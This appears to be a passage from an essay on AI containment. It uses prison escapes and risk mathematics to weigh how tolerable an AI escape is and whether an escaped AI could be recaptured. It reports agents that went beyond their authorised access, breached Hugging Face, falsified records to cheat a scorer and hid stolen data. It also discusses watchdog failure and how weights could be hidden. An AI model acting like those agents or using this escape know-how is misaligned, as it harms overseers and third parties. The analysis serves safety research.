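HMPPS's record looks better because of when its 29 years begin. They leave out the two men who escaped from Gartree in 1987 and two high-risk prisoners who escaped from Brixton in July 1991 after producing a gun and taking an officer hostage. The Home Secretary described the Brixton escape in the Home Office's *Report of HM Chief Inspector Prisons into the Brixton Escape* (1991). A count from 1987 would include at least six escapes.

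It is reasonable to give more weight to recent decades because prisons have changed, partly in response to earlier failures. After a run of escapes that included Blake's, Jenkins ordered floodlights, alarms on the walls, dog patrols and direct radio links to the police. The classes of escape risk came after the Gartree escape. The two escapes in 29 years happened after the prison system had already lost several of its most dangerous prisoners and learned from it, an advantage that the first custodians of a dangerous AI would lack.

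The record also covers only prisoners whom officials had correctly identified as dangerous. If they put a dangerous man in Category B and he escapes, his escape doesn't count as a Category A escape. Jenkins warned the Commons that no system of categories would ever be perfect, and gave the example of Frank Mitchell, whom the newspapers called the "Mad Axeman". Mitchell escaped in December 1966 after the staff at Dartmoor had let him join a trusted working party outside the prison. Mountbatten thought that was a mistake, but he saw a good case for letting Mitchell work outside under closer supervision. Jenkins pointed out that Mitchell might have escaped from a closely supervised party too. He said such decisions look sensible until they go wrong, and the public never hears about the many that go well.

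### Crime directed from a cell

A prisoner can also do irreversible harm without escaping. *The El Chapo model of AI containment* (Said, 2023) uses imprisoned crime bosses to explain how software confined to a computer could do much damage. In Said's account, the New York gangster Vincent Basciano ordered killings from prison. Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug trafficker known as El Chapo, led the Sinaloa Cartel from his cell through other people. He bribed "nearly everyone" there, which eventually let him escape, and ordered the murder of one guard who tried to stop him.

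These are outside actions, so they don't appear in escape statistics. If a Category A prisoner ordered a murder on a smuggled phone, HMPPS's escape total would stay at two. Recapture can't remedy such actions, because the prisoner never left. Guzmán is now in a high-security prison in Colorado, but putting him there could not reverse any killing he had already ordered.

Said calls Guzmán an existence proof, and Said's examples do show that a captive with no physical access to his victims can have people killed. They cannot show how often this happens, because Said chose some of the most notorious prisoners in history. They also depend on money and obedient subordinates, which Guzmán already had through his cartel before he went to prison. A newly built, boxed AI that talked to one gatekeeper would have to acquire both through that conversation.

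Said answers with a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which companies give an AI the resources it needs. They let AIs manage their finances because it is profitable, and some also use AIs for physical security. An AI in that position could bribe or threaten one employee, then use that person to recruit others. But its developers would have stopped boxing it by then, so the scenario is a better argument against giving a powerful AI money and employees than against the idea that a box could hold one.

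Said also argues that Guzmán's Mexican prison was stricter than the controls on AI in 2023. The prison let Guzmán talk to only a few outsiders, whereas anyone on the internet could start a conversation with an AI. It barred inmates from reading the internet, while AIs had been trained on almost all of it. There was only one Guzmán, but some companies were publishing their models' weights for anyone to copy. His comparison is about what a captive can reach from inside, which a custodian can restrict without strengthening the walls. The officers who listened to Blake's visitors in 1961 were imposing this kind of restriction, but he still found helpers among his fellow prisoners.

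## How does an irreversible failure change the breach rate that can be tolerated?

After Britain's prison service lost George Blake for good, it still held its other prisoners and could improve its security. An AI's custodian might have no such second chance. The failure rate a custodian can accept depends heavily on whether it has one, as two simple models show.

### If custodians can repair an escape

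Suppose a prison system loses *r* prisoners a year, and each stays free for *T* years on average. If both numbers stay constant, an average of *rT* prisoners are at large at any time. In the year to March 2026, 143 prisoners escaped, absconded or failed to return. If they stayed free for three months on average (an invented figure), about 36 would be at large on a typical day. The total does not grow over the years, because the police catch old fugitives as fast as prisons lose new ones.

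Now let *h* be the harm that a fugitive does per year at large, and *c* the cost of recapturing one. Each escape then costs *hT* + *c*, and the yearly cost of escapes is

*r*(*hT* + *c*)

This stays finite however long the prisons operate. A society willing to bear a yearly cost of *C* can tolerate *C*/(*hT* + *c*) escapes a year, so faster recapture makes a higher escape rate tolerable. If recapture itself is cheap, halving *T* nearly doubles the tolerable rate.

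In the model, the system of custody recovers from an escape even when a victim does not. A murder by an escapee is irreversible and counts towards *h*, but the system can still catch the murderer and carry on.

*T* must be finite, and one fugitive who is never caught can raise it a lot. Blake was free for 54 years. If the other 85 prisoners who escaped from closed prisons in 1966 had each been free for a month, the average for all 86 would still have been more than eight months, and Blake would have accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total time at large. If fugitives neither died nor came back, their number would grow by *r* every year, and the yearly harm would grow with it.

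### If the first escape is final

In the second model, the first escape is an irreversible failure on such a scale that no custodian can carry on afterwards. The number at large no longer matters, only the chance that there is never an escape. As in the estimate for Category A prisoners, each exposure has the same failure probability *p* and is independent of the others, so the chance of getting through *n* of them without an escape is

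(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The approximation is accurate when *p* is small. The product *pn* is the number of escapes a prison manager would expect over the same period if custody continued after each one. When *pn* is 1, the chance of no escape is about 37%, and when it is 5, the chance is under 1%. For any fixed *p* above zero, the chance of no escape approaches zero as the number of exposures grows.

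The escort contractors' record shows how demanding this is. They lost 11 prisoners in 589,420 journeys, and HMPPS reports that their rate has stayed below one in 30,000 every year since its figures began in 2013. That is a good record for moving ordinary prisoners. But with an average of 11 losses a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−11), or about 1 in 60,000. To have a 99% chance of a year without a loss, the contractors would need a *p* of about 1.7 in 100 million, roughly 1,100 times lower than their actual rate. At their actual rate, the chance of a loss passes 1% after about 540 journeys, which they make in eight hours.

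The 1,100-fold figure is uncertain, because 11 losses in one year are compatible with a long-run average of about 5.5 to 20 a year. The necessary improvement could therefore be anywhere from 550-fold to 2,000-fold. It is probably larger than the official count implies, because the 15-minute rule leaves out the quickest recaptures, which would also be losses if an escape were final at once.

A custodian must also decide how much total risk to accept. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during the period the developer proposes to run it. The paper gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance. The table shows the highest *p* that keeps the total chance of escape within 0.1%, and within a looser limit of 1%.

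| Number of exposures | Highest *p* for a 1% total chance | Highest *p* for a 0.1% total chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 589,420 (a year of escort journeys) | 1 in 59 million | 1 in 590 million |
| 17.7 million (30 years of them) | 1 in 1.8 billion | 1 in 18 billion |

### Limited exposure and falling risk

The chance of an escape approaches certainty only if the exposures never end and *p* does not fall, and neither has to be true of a confined AI. If a developer questioned an AI 500 times and then deleted it, the total chance of escape would be just under 1%, even with a failure probability no better than the escort contractors'. This is the mathematical case for proposals to limit how much people use a dangerous AI. Counting the exposures differently does not reduce the risk, because a custodian who counts a month of conversation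 as one exposure instead of a thousand has a smaller *n* but a correspondingly larger *p*.

If *p* changes from one exposure to the next, the chance of never having an escape is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) and so on. As long as no single *p* equals 1, this product is above zero if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite, and zero if the sum grows without limit. Suppose the chance of escape is 1% in the first year and halves each year after. The yearly chances add up to 2%, and the custodian has about a 98% chance of never losing the captive.

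If the yearly chance of escape falls too slowly, an escape is eventually certain, although the risk may be too small to worry about in practice. For example, if the chance is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit. But the chance of an escape in the first century is only about 5%, and it would take nearly 10^30 years to reach 50%. The total risk over the period that matters is therefore a better guide than the risk over unlimited time.

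Unlike a prison service, a custodian in the second model could learn only from breaches and foiled attempts, and would have to learn faster than the captive. If the developer kept replacing the confined AI with a more capable one, *p* might rise.

*p* may also be zero because the captive never tries to leave. Clymer and colleagues compare the grounds for thinking an AI safe to the reasons a person might not steal a diamond. He may be an infant, he may be in jail, or he may be someone who does not steal. If there is a 90% chance that a particular AI is of the last kind, the chance of never having an escape is at least 90%, however many exposures there are. That reassurance would come from knowing something about the AI, and confinement contributes only by giving people time to learn it.

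### Attempts that fail first

Clymer and colleagues call the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* "naive" as an estimate of the risk from many AI systems, partly because developers can react when they see an attempt fail. Even if an escape cannot be undone, a failed attempt gives the custodian a warning.

They consider a strict policy under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one making a competent attempt at catastrophe. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the developer catches it (*c* is no longer a cost). With the remaining probability, 1 − *s* − *c*, the attempt fails unnoticed and the AI can try again. The chance that a success comes before a catch is then

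*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)^2 *s* + … = *s*/(*s* + *c*)

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the developer catches half of all attempts, the chance that the AI escapes before it is caught is about 2%, even if it would otherwise keep trying forever. If the developer catches only one attempt in twenty, the chance is about 17%. The risk depends on how much more likely a catch is than a success, and keeping it at 1% requires a catch to be 99 times as likely. The overall risk is this figure multiplied by the chance that an AI ever makes a competent attempt, which might be small.

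This result is much more hopeful than the escort calculation, but it depends on attempts being independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that attempts are not independent, because an AI that fails unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time. To allow for this, they suggest giving the AI a generous number of practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

The attempts also have to come one at a time. Clymer and colleagues describe a "blitzkrieg", in which many AI systems attack at once so that nobody has time to respond. If a hundred systems each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

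Finally, the developer has to act on the attempts it catches. If it restarted the same system under the same controls after every catch, each restart would carry the 2% risk, and after 35 rounds an escape would be about as likely as not. The benefit of catching an attempt therefore comes from shutting the system down for good or correcting whatever made the attempt possible. A developer under pressure to resume sales may do neither.

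### Several guards

The other way to get a very low *p* is to arrange the confinement so that an escape succeeds only if several guards fail at once. If three guards each miss one escape attempt in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three miss the same attempt one time in a million. The escort contractors could in principle get their 1,100-fold improvement by adding two independent checks that each fail one time in 33.

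The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the chance that three guards all fail is

P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has) × P(third fails, given that both have)

Suppose each guard still misses one attempt in a hundred, but a tenth of those misses come from tricks that fool all three. The chance that all three miss an attempt is then slightly more than 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times higher than if their misses were independent. A fourth guard with the same weakness would hardly lower that chance, so a custodian who wants more safety would do better to look for the shared weakness than to hire more guards.

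In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a car designer who cannot rule out a snapped brake cable applies the same principle by fitting independent brakes to each wheel, so that the driver can still stop. Guards are less likely than brakes to fail independently, because a captive can search for one trick that works on all of them.

Clymer and colleagues apply the idea to an AI whose actions are checked by "watchdog" models, and list several reasons why the watchdogs might fail together. They may have learned from similar data and so make similar mistakes. A user may find a prompt that both makes the AI misbehave and disables its watchdogs. Somebody may have trained all the models to misbehave when they see a secret phrase, or the models may be waiting for a moment when they can all defect. Developers can reduce the first problem by training watchdogs on different data, and can test whether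 their mistakes still coincide. It is harder to test whether models are waiting to defect. Clymer and colleagues are especially doubtful about an AI and a watchdog that see many of the same inputs, and think coordinated failure would be more surprising in a larger organisation of many such groups.

The front-door guard in the Eclipse Phase discussion was useful because he had not been exposed to whatever won over the cell-block guard. A second guard in the cell-block conversation would have added much less protection.

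Layers of this kind also determine how many breaches a custodian can tolerate. A custodian who accepts a 1% chance of losing the captive can tolerate about 10,000 breaches if each has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an escape, but only one if each has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The one-in-a-million figure is realistic only if the remaining barriers do not fail for the same reason as the first.

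### The value of waiting

These formulas give the chance of an escape but don't determine whether anyone should run the risk. Environmental economists found a reason for extra caution about irreversible choices that does not depend on fear of disaster. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replaced uncertain values with their averages would make irreversible choices too often, even if they were indifferent to risk.

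An invented example shows why. Building the road is worth 12 units. The forest is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, and the planners will learn which in a year. A planner who uses the forest's average value, 10, builds at once and gets 12. One who waits keeps the forest if it is worth 20 and builds if it is worthless, for an average of 16. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 4. If planners could restore the forest at no cost, they would not have this reason to wait.

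The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this extra amount quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It credits the idea to Henry and to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

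The same reasoning seems to apply to a confined AI. A custodian can release the AI later but may be unable to confine it again, so it can be right to keep it confined even when release looks slightly better on average. But waiting helps only if the custodian learns something in the meantime. According to Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher had in mind information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. People can learn much of what they want to know about an AI only by running it, and every session gives it a chance to escape. A custodian who leaves the AI switched off can still choose later whether to release it, but learns only from research done elsewhere. One who studies it accepts a small risk of losing that choice altogether.

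### Ruin

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In one of his examples, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine to do so.

Bostrom argued that people learned to manage dangers such as epidemics, car accidents and earthquakes by trial and error, limiting the damage and doing better next time. That method cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it, so people have to foresee such disasters and pay to prevent them. His argument applies fully to an AI's escape if the escape would be that bad, but it applies less to earlier breaches and failed attempts, because custodians can still learn from those if they notice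 them.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, drew a stricter conclusion from the mathematics of ruin. A gambler who keeps taking a small risk of losing his whole fortune will eventually lose it with probability 1, even if each bet looks reasonable, and he then has nothing left to bet. Taleb and colleagues therefore want policymakers to treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They add that permanent harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

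They confine this rule to harm that could spread through the whole world. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because a reactor accident does local damage that people can weigh against the benefits. By the same test, prison escapes are a matter for ordinary risk management. An AI's escape would fall under the rule only if the harm could spread without limit, which is disputed.

The argument about repetition is correct on its own assumptions. A one-in-10,000 risk of ruin per exposure, the example that Taleb and colleagues use, adds up to a 63% chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures. After ten exposures the chance is only 0.1%, so a custodian who can really stop after ten has no reason to treat ruin as inevitable. But each further exposure will look as harmless as the last, so a custodian who judges every session separately may never find a reason to stop. A limit works only if someone sets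 it beforehand and keeps to it.

The claim about infinite harm is less convincing. If any chance of ruin is infinitely harmful, a chance of one in a billion is as bad as one in ten, and a custodian gains nothing by adding a guard. The rule also cannot rank the options when all of them carry some risk of ruin. Refusing to use an AI, for example, might leave people without a defence against a pandemic. Taleb and colleagues avoid some of these problems by treating certain risks as practically zero, but someone then has to set the threshold, which brings back the tolerable *p* that the rule was meant to replace.

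### What precaution costs

Sunstein (2008) noted in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If irreversibility alone justified extreme caution, nobody could do anything.

Sunstein offered two narrower meanings of "irreversible". In one, an irreversible choice removes options that people may later want, so it is worth paying a premium to keep them. In the other, a loss is irreversible because nothing can properly replace what was lost, such as an extinct species. He did not think irreplaceable things were infinitely valuable. Both meanings allow for degrees, so the contrast between the two models is less sharp than it first appears. A prison escape removes options for a few victims, while the escape Bostrom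 feared would remove them for nearly everyone. Many possible AI escapes would fall between these, and a custodian would need parts of both models for those.

Precaution also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein gives the example of a five-year delay in drilling for oil in Alaska, which leaves people without that oil in the meantime. If confining an AI delayed a medicine by five years, some patients who could have lived would die. The irreversibility of an escape therefore does not by itself justify confinement. But custodians can end a delay as soon as they learn that it is unnecessary, and they cannot undo an escape, so confinement usually has the greater option value.

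Anyone who accepts that the loss is finite should also accept some risk of it. Suppose each exposure brings a benefit *B*, and an escape would cause a loss *L*. On average, an exposure is worthwhile if

*p* < *B*/*L*

If *L* is a hundred million times *B*, the tolerable *p* is one in a hundred million, which is tiny but not zero. The rule also partly resolves the gambler's problem, because the benefits may exceed the loss even if ruin is certain in the long run. A custodian who keeps going has 1/*p* exposures on average up to the first escape, and so collects an average benefit of *B*/*p*, which is more than *L* whenever *p* is below the threshold.

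That answer relies on averages, and people are entitled to be more cautious about a gamble that the world can lose only once. The people who collect *B*, such as a developer's shareholders, may also be a small minority of those who would suffer *L*. For both reasons, a government might reasonably set the limit well below *B*/*L*. Regulators already set stricter limits for worse outcomes. Clymer and colleagues cite, for example, the International Civil Aviation Organization's five-by-five grid of severity and likelihood. They recommend the same approach for AI, with a much lower limit for the total disempowerment of humanity than for an accident that kills between 10 and 100 people.

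## Could an escaped AI be recaptured?

A manhunt ends when the police catch the escapee. To recapture an AI, its custodian would have to notice that a copy had left, and investigators would have to find every copy. Someone would then have to stop the machines running them and make sure that no stored weights remained from which the AI could start again. If people could do all this before the AI did much harm, its custodian could tolerate an occasional escape, as a prison service does.

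### Noticing the loss

A headcount reveals a missing prisoner, but a similar check would not reveal that an AI had escaped by copying itself, because the original would still be in place. The custodian would have to see the copy leaving or recognise its effects outside.

A custodian has some chance of noticing an AI's escape because its weights are a large file that takes time to send. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Slowing the connection gives the custodian more time to stop the transfer, but only if someone is watching the traffic.

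An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a developer notices that something has gone wrong. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, AI programs that can take actions such as running commands, and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

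Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they hoped to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could cheat it. They were not trying to escape.

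Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents interfering with its internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

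OpenAI learned of its part in the attack 12 days after its agents had reached the internet and a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if later agents had not set off an alarm. The table compares this attack with two others in which the agents targeted OpenAI itself.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Ended | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring picked up part of it on 27 June, and staff found the rest on 5 July | 5 July, when OpenAI took the server offline | An outage, since repaired |
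| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended | Private code and data copied, some of it to public places |
| Agents take control of more of OpenAI's internal systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm the same day | OpenAI began containing it on 20 July | Systems that OpenAI had to rebuild |

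OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. After the alarm on 27 June, staff traced the activity to the right evaluation, but those on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after taking the compromised server offline, and agents were on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

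This matters for the calculation in which a developer withdraws its AI after catching a failed attempt, because the risk there depended on how much likelier a catch was than a success. The alarm on 27 June would count as a catch if catching meant only detecting something odd and finding its source. But it did not protect Hugging Face, because nobody recognised what the alarm meant and stopped the agents. A realistic chance of a catch has to include recognising the attempt and stopping it, so it will be lower than the chance that an alarm goes off.

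Custodians also rely on records of what an AI has done, and the agents had learned to falsify some of theirs. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents' recorded reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program, not people. But the investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had, and a prison that needed inmates to search the cells would have a similar problem.

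People might also notice an attack without knowing that an AI is behind it. In *Infinite Potential*, the American research organisation RAND describes an exercise it ran in which participants played senior officials advising the US president about a global cyberattack. They needed above all to know who was responsible, since this would shape the international response. About a week into the game, the organisers told them that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The script set that timing, so real investigators might take more or less time to find out.

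### An outside action, not an escape

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents acted on another company's machines, but OpenAI's account describes no copy of either model running anywhere except on OpenAI's own computers, which the company could switch off. The small programs the agents left on Hugging Face's machines were not AIs. They collected orders every few seconds and could do little once the agents stopped sending them.

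The off switch made less difference than it should have because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, largely because many agents' runs had ended. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack eight days later. With larger budgets, the agents might have continued throughout those eight days.

The attack also did some irreversible harm, although nothing escaped. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and keys. But the agents had downloaded four of its private code repositories and other private data, and had put some of what they took into public datasets. Deleting those files does not guarantee that nobody else has a copy.

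### Could a model set itself up elsewhere?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests whether models have the skills to set up copies of themselves on new machines. It uses RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks covering four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and keeping it running there. In one task, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services use. In another, it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet.

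The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks, with each model normally attempting each task ten times. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

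A 60% success rate on these tasks does not mean a 60% chance of escape. The tasks are simplified, and a real AI would have to complete several in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of the four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time, and the real figure would be lower because models do worse at the later stages. But an AI that failed to buy computing power from one company could try another, and repeated attempts would make success more likely unless the failures alerted someone.

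These results also cover only models released up to October 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found working credentials, used outside accounts for storage, and sent commands to another company's machines. They did not use these skills to copy themselves, so the attack does not show that they could have. But it is a reason not to assume that the institute's reassuring judgement about 2025 models still applies.

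### Finding every copy

Like a human fugitive, an escaped AI needs supplies, including processors, electricity and storage for its weights. A large model usually needs expensive chips, many of which are in data centres whose owners can see who is using them, expect to be paid, and can disconnect a customer. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, points out that an escaped AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices and overcome their defences, while its pursuers had whole data centres.

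An escaped AI has the great advantage of being able to be in many places at once. If investigators have a chance *q* of finding each copy, and the searches are independent, their chance of finding all *k* copies is *q*^*k*. With *q* at 91%, roughly the one-year recapture rate in Peterson's American sample, they would find all ten of ten copies 39% of the time.

A delay in noticing an escape makes recapture much less likely. Suppose an AI doubled its copies every two days and nobody noticed for 12 days, as long as OpenAI took in July. There would then be 64 copies. Even with a *q* of 91%, which would be a good recapture rate for a police force, the chance of finding them all would be about 0.2%. For a 90% chance, *q* would have to be about 99.8%. The doubling time is invented, and the institute's results suggest that the models of 2025 could not have sustained it.

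The searches might not be independent, which would help the investigators. If every copy had the same weights file, a cloud company could search all its machines for that file and find many copies at once. An AI could defeat this search by encrypting its weights or splitting them up. In July, an agent did both to a 16-megabyte private archive before storing it in a public dataset. But hiding a terabyte of weights while running them would be much harder.

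Copies can also multiply during the search. Let *R* be the average number of new copies that each running copy makes before somebody stops it. If *R* is below 1, the copies eventually die out. If *R* is above 1, they may still die out by luck while there are few of them. In a simple model where copying and stopping happen at constant rates, the chance of this is (1/*R*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of copies at the start. If *R* is 2, the chance is one half for a single copy but only about one in a thousand for ten.

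Starting the search early matters more for an escaped AI than for an escaped prisoner. A prisoner may be harder to find after two weeks, but an AI could also have made copies of itself by then, all of which would have to be found.

*R* also determines which model of failure applies. In the model of repairable failure, the number of prisoners at large stayed steady because fugitives did not create more fugitives. An AI's escape would fit this model if *R* were below 1, except that each escape would produce 1/(1 − *R*) copies on average, including the first. If *R* were well above 1, one escape could be final, and the custodian would need the much lower failure probability of the second model. Scarce chips, high costs and monitoring by data centres keep *R* down. *R* rises if the AI can hide, earn money or run on cheaper machines.

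### Stopping the machines and destroying the weights

Once investigators have found a copy in a commercial data centre, the owner can disconnect it, which is easier than arresting an armed man. A copy in another country is harder to shut down because investigators need help from that country's government or courts. Police chasing a human fugitive have the same problem, but only in one country at a time. An AI might have copies in 20 countries on the same day, and it would keep running if just one government refused to cooperate.

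Some hosts might also want to keep an escaped AI, as the Soviet Union was glad to keep George Blake. A government that found a leading American model on its territory might see it as valuable technology obtained for nothing. A criminal group might think the same, as might a company making money from the AI's work.

Even a developer searching its own machines can miss something. After 20 July, OpenAI set out to shut down every model in the same family as its internal research model. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all the work that used these models. They then found another little-used checkpoint, a saved version of a model, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was not looking for a hidden model, and it may not have treated the last checkpoint as urgent. But it controlled the computers and could search its own records, and it would have had neither advantage if the copies had been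 elsewhere.

Stored weights are harder to find than a running copy because they use no electricity and do nothing noticeable. An AI stored on a disk in a drawer cannot harm anyone, but it could start again ten years later if somebody ran it. A prison governor can confirm a recapture by looking into the cell, whereas an AI's custodian could confirm only that nobody knew of any remaining copies.

An escaped AI may also leave behind things that another AI can use, much as a second prisoner might use the first one's ladder. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained control of a server using material that earlier agents had left in its storage. Investigators would therefore have to remove the escaped AI's tools and stolen passwords as well as its weights.

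### Measures with worldwide reach

If an AI had already spread around the world, its pursuers might consider more drastic measures than disconnecting one machine at a time. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined some that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect. He considered an AI that threatened people on a large scale and could survive without anyone to maintain its machines.

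| Measure | How it would work | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics on the ground | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield electronics, and each explosion strongly affects only a small area |
| Internet shutdown | Governments and companies disable the systems that direct traffic, or disconnect major junctions | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | The internet has many alternative routes, and the AI would survive on machines it already occupied |
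| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power that the AI needs | Other users lose computing power too, and people may be unable to remove the programs afterwards | Nobody has built them, and the AI might learn to destroy them |
| Hunter-killer AI | Another AI finds the fugitive and deletes it | People might lose control of the hunter | Restrictions that keep the hunter under control might make it too weak |

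Vermeer thought the pulse might not be viable. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the pulse's strength tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. He estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war. The pulse might also do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI.

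An internet shutdown might be possible for a time. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If all 13 went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once other computers' stored records had expired. But this would hinder people much more than a capable AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would take longer, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important cables might disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

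Even shutting down the internet would only slow the AI's spread. People would still have to remove it from every machine it occupied and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer considered the AI tools relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter AI would have one advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres. He was unsure whether it could be strong enough to win and still remain under human control. A custodian who released one would also be relying on a second powerful AI, which might also escape and need to be recaptured.

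Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. This applies to the last stage of a failed recapture, not the first days after an escape. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thought would probably be better when investigators knew where the AI was. He also left out anything that needed long negotiations with other countries. His results therefore support acting early and agreeing on a plan beforehand, but they do not show that every escape would be impossible to undo.

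### Would early escapes give a warning?

One argument for expecting to learn from early escapes is that the first AIs likely to escape would be weak. The models of 2025 were poor at keeping themselves running on new machines, so an escaped copy would probably have lasted only a short time, and its developer would probably have learned a lot from the escape. AI developers could then improve their security, as British prisons did after Blake's escape.

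The harm from an early escape might also be limited because other people would soon have similar models. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An escaped model would then be only a few months ahead of what was freely available, much as a prisoner who escapes near the end of his sentence gains only a few months of freedom. But the institute also values that gap because it gives defenders time to prepare for what open models will be able to do, and an escape would take away some of that time. An AI acting on its own for a purpose nobody chose may also be more dangerous than an equally capable one that does what its users ask.

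On the opposing view, recapture will work only until AIs reach some level of capability, and nobody can say beforehand where that level is. In the calculation with *R*, every escape ends in recapture as long as *R* is below 1, and each recapture may make the custodian more confident. Once *R* is above 1, the same methods can fail permanently.

There might still be a warning, because escapes would get bigger as *R* rose. An escape would produce two copies on average if *R* were 0.5, ten if it were 0.9 and 100 if it were 0.99. Investigators who counted the copies after each recapture could see *R* approaching 1. But they would need several escapes to measure the trend, since the number of copies would vary a lot by chance, and *R* would have to rise gradually. If it jumped from 0.5 for one model to 2 for its successor, a few easy recaptures would be followed by an escape that nobody could reverse.

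The AIs that escaped early might also be unrepresentative. An AI that understood its chances would have a reason to wait until it could survive outside, so the early escapees would be those that misjudged their chances or, like the agents in July, were not thinking about survival at all. Recapturing them would be little evidence that a more patient AI could be recaptured.

Developers also have to act on the warnings they get. OpenAI had warning signs in May and June 2026, but the attack still happened in July. The company has since shut down the internal research model that was mainly responsible and published a plan to improve its security. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one.

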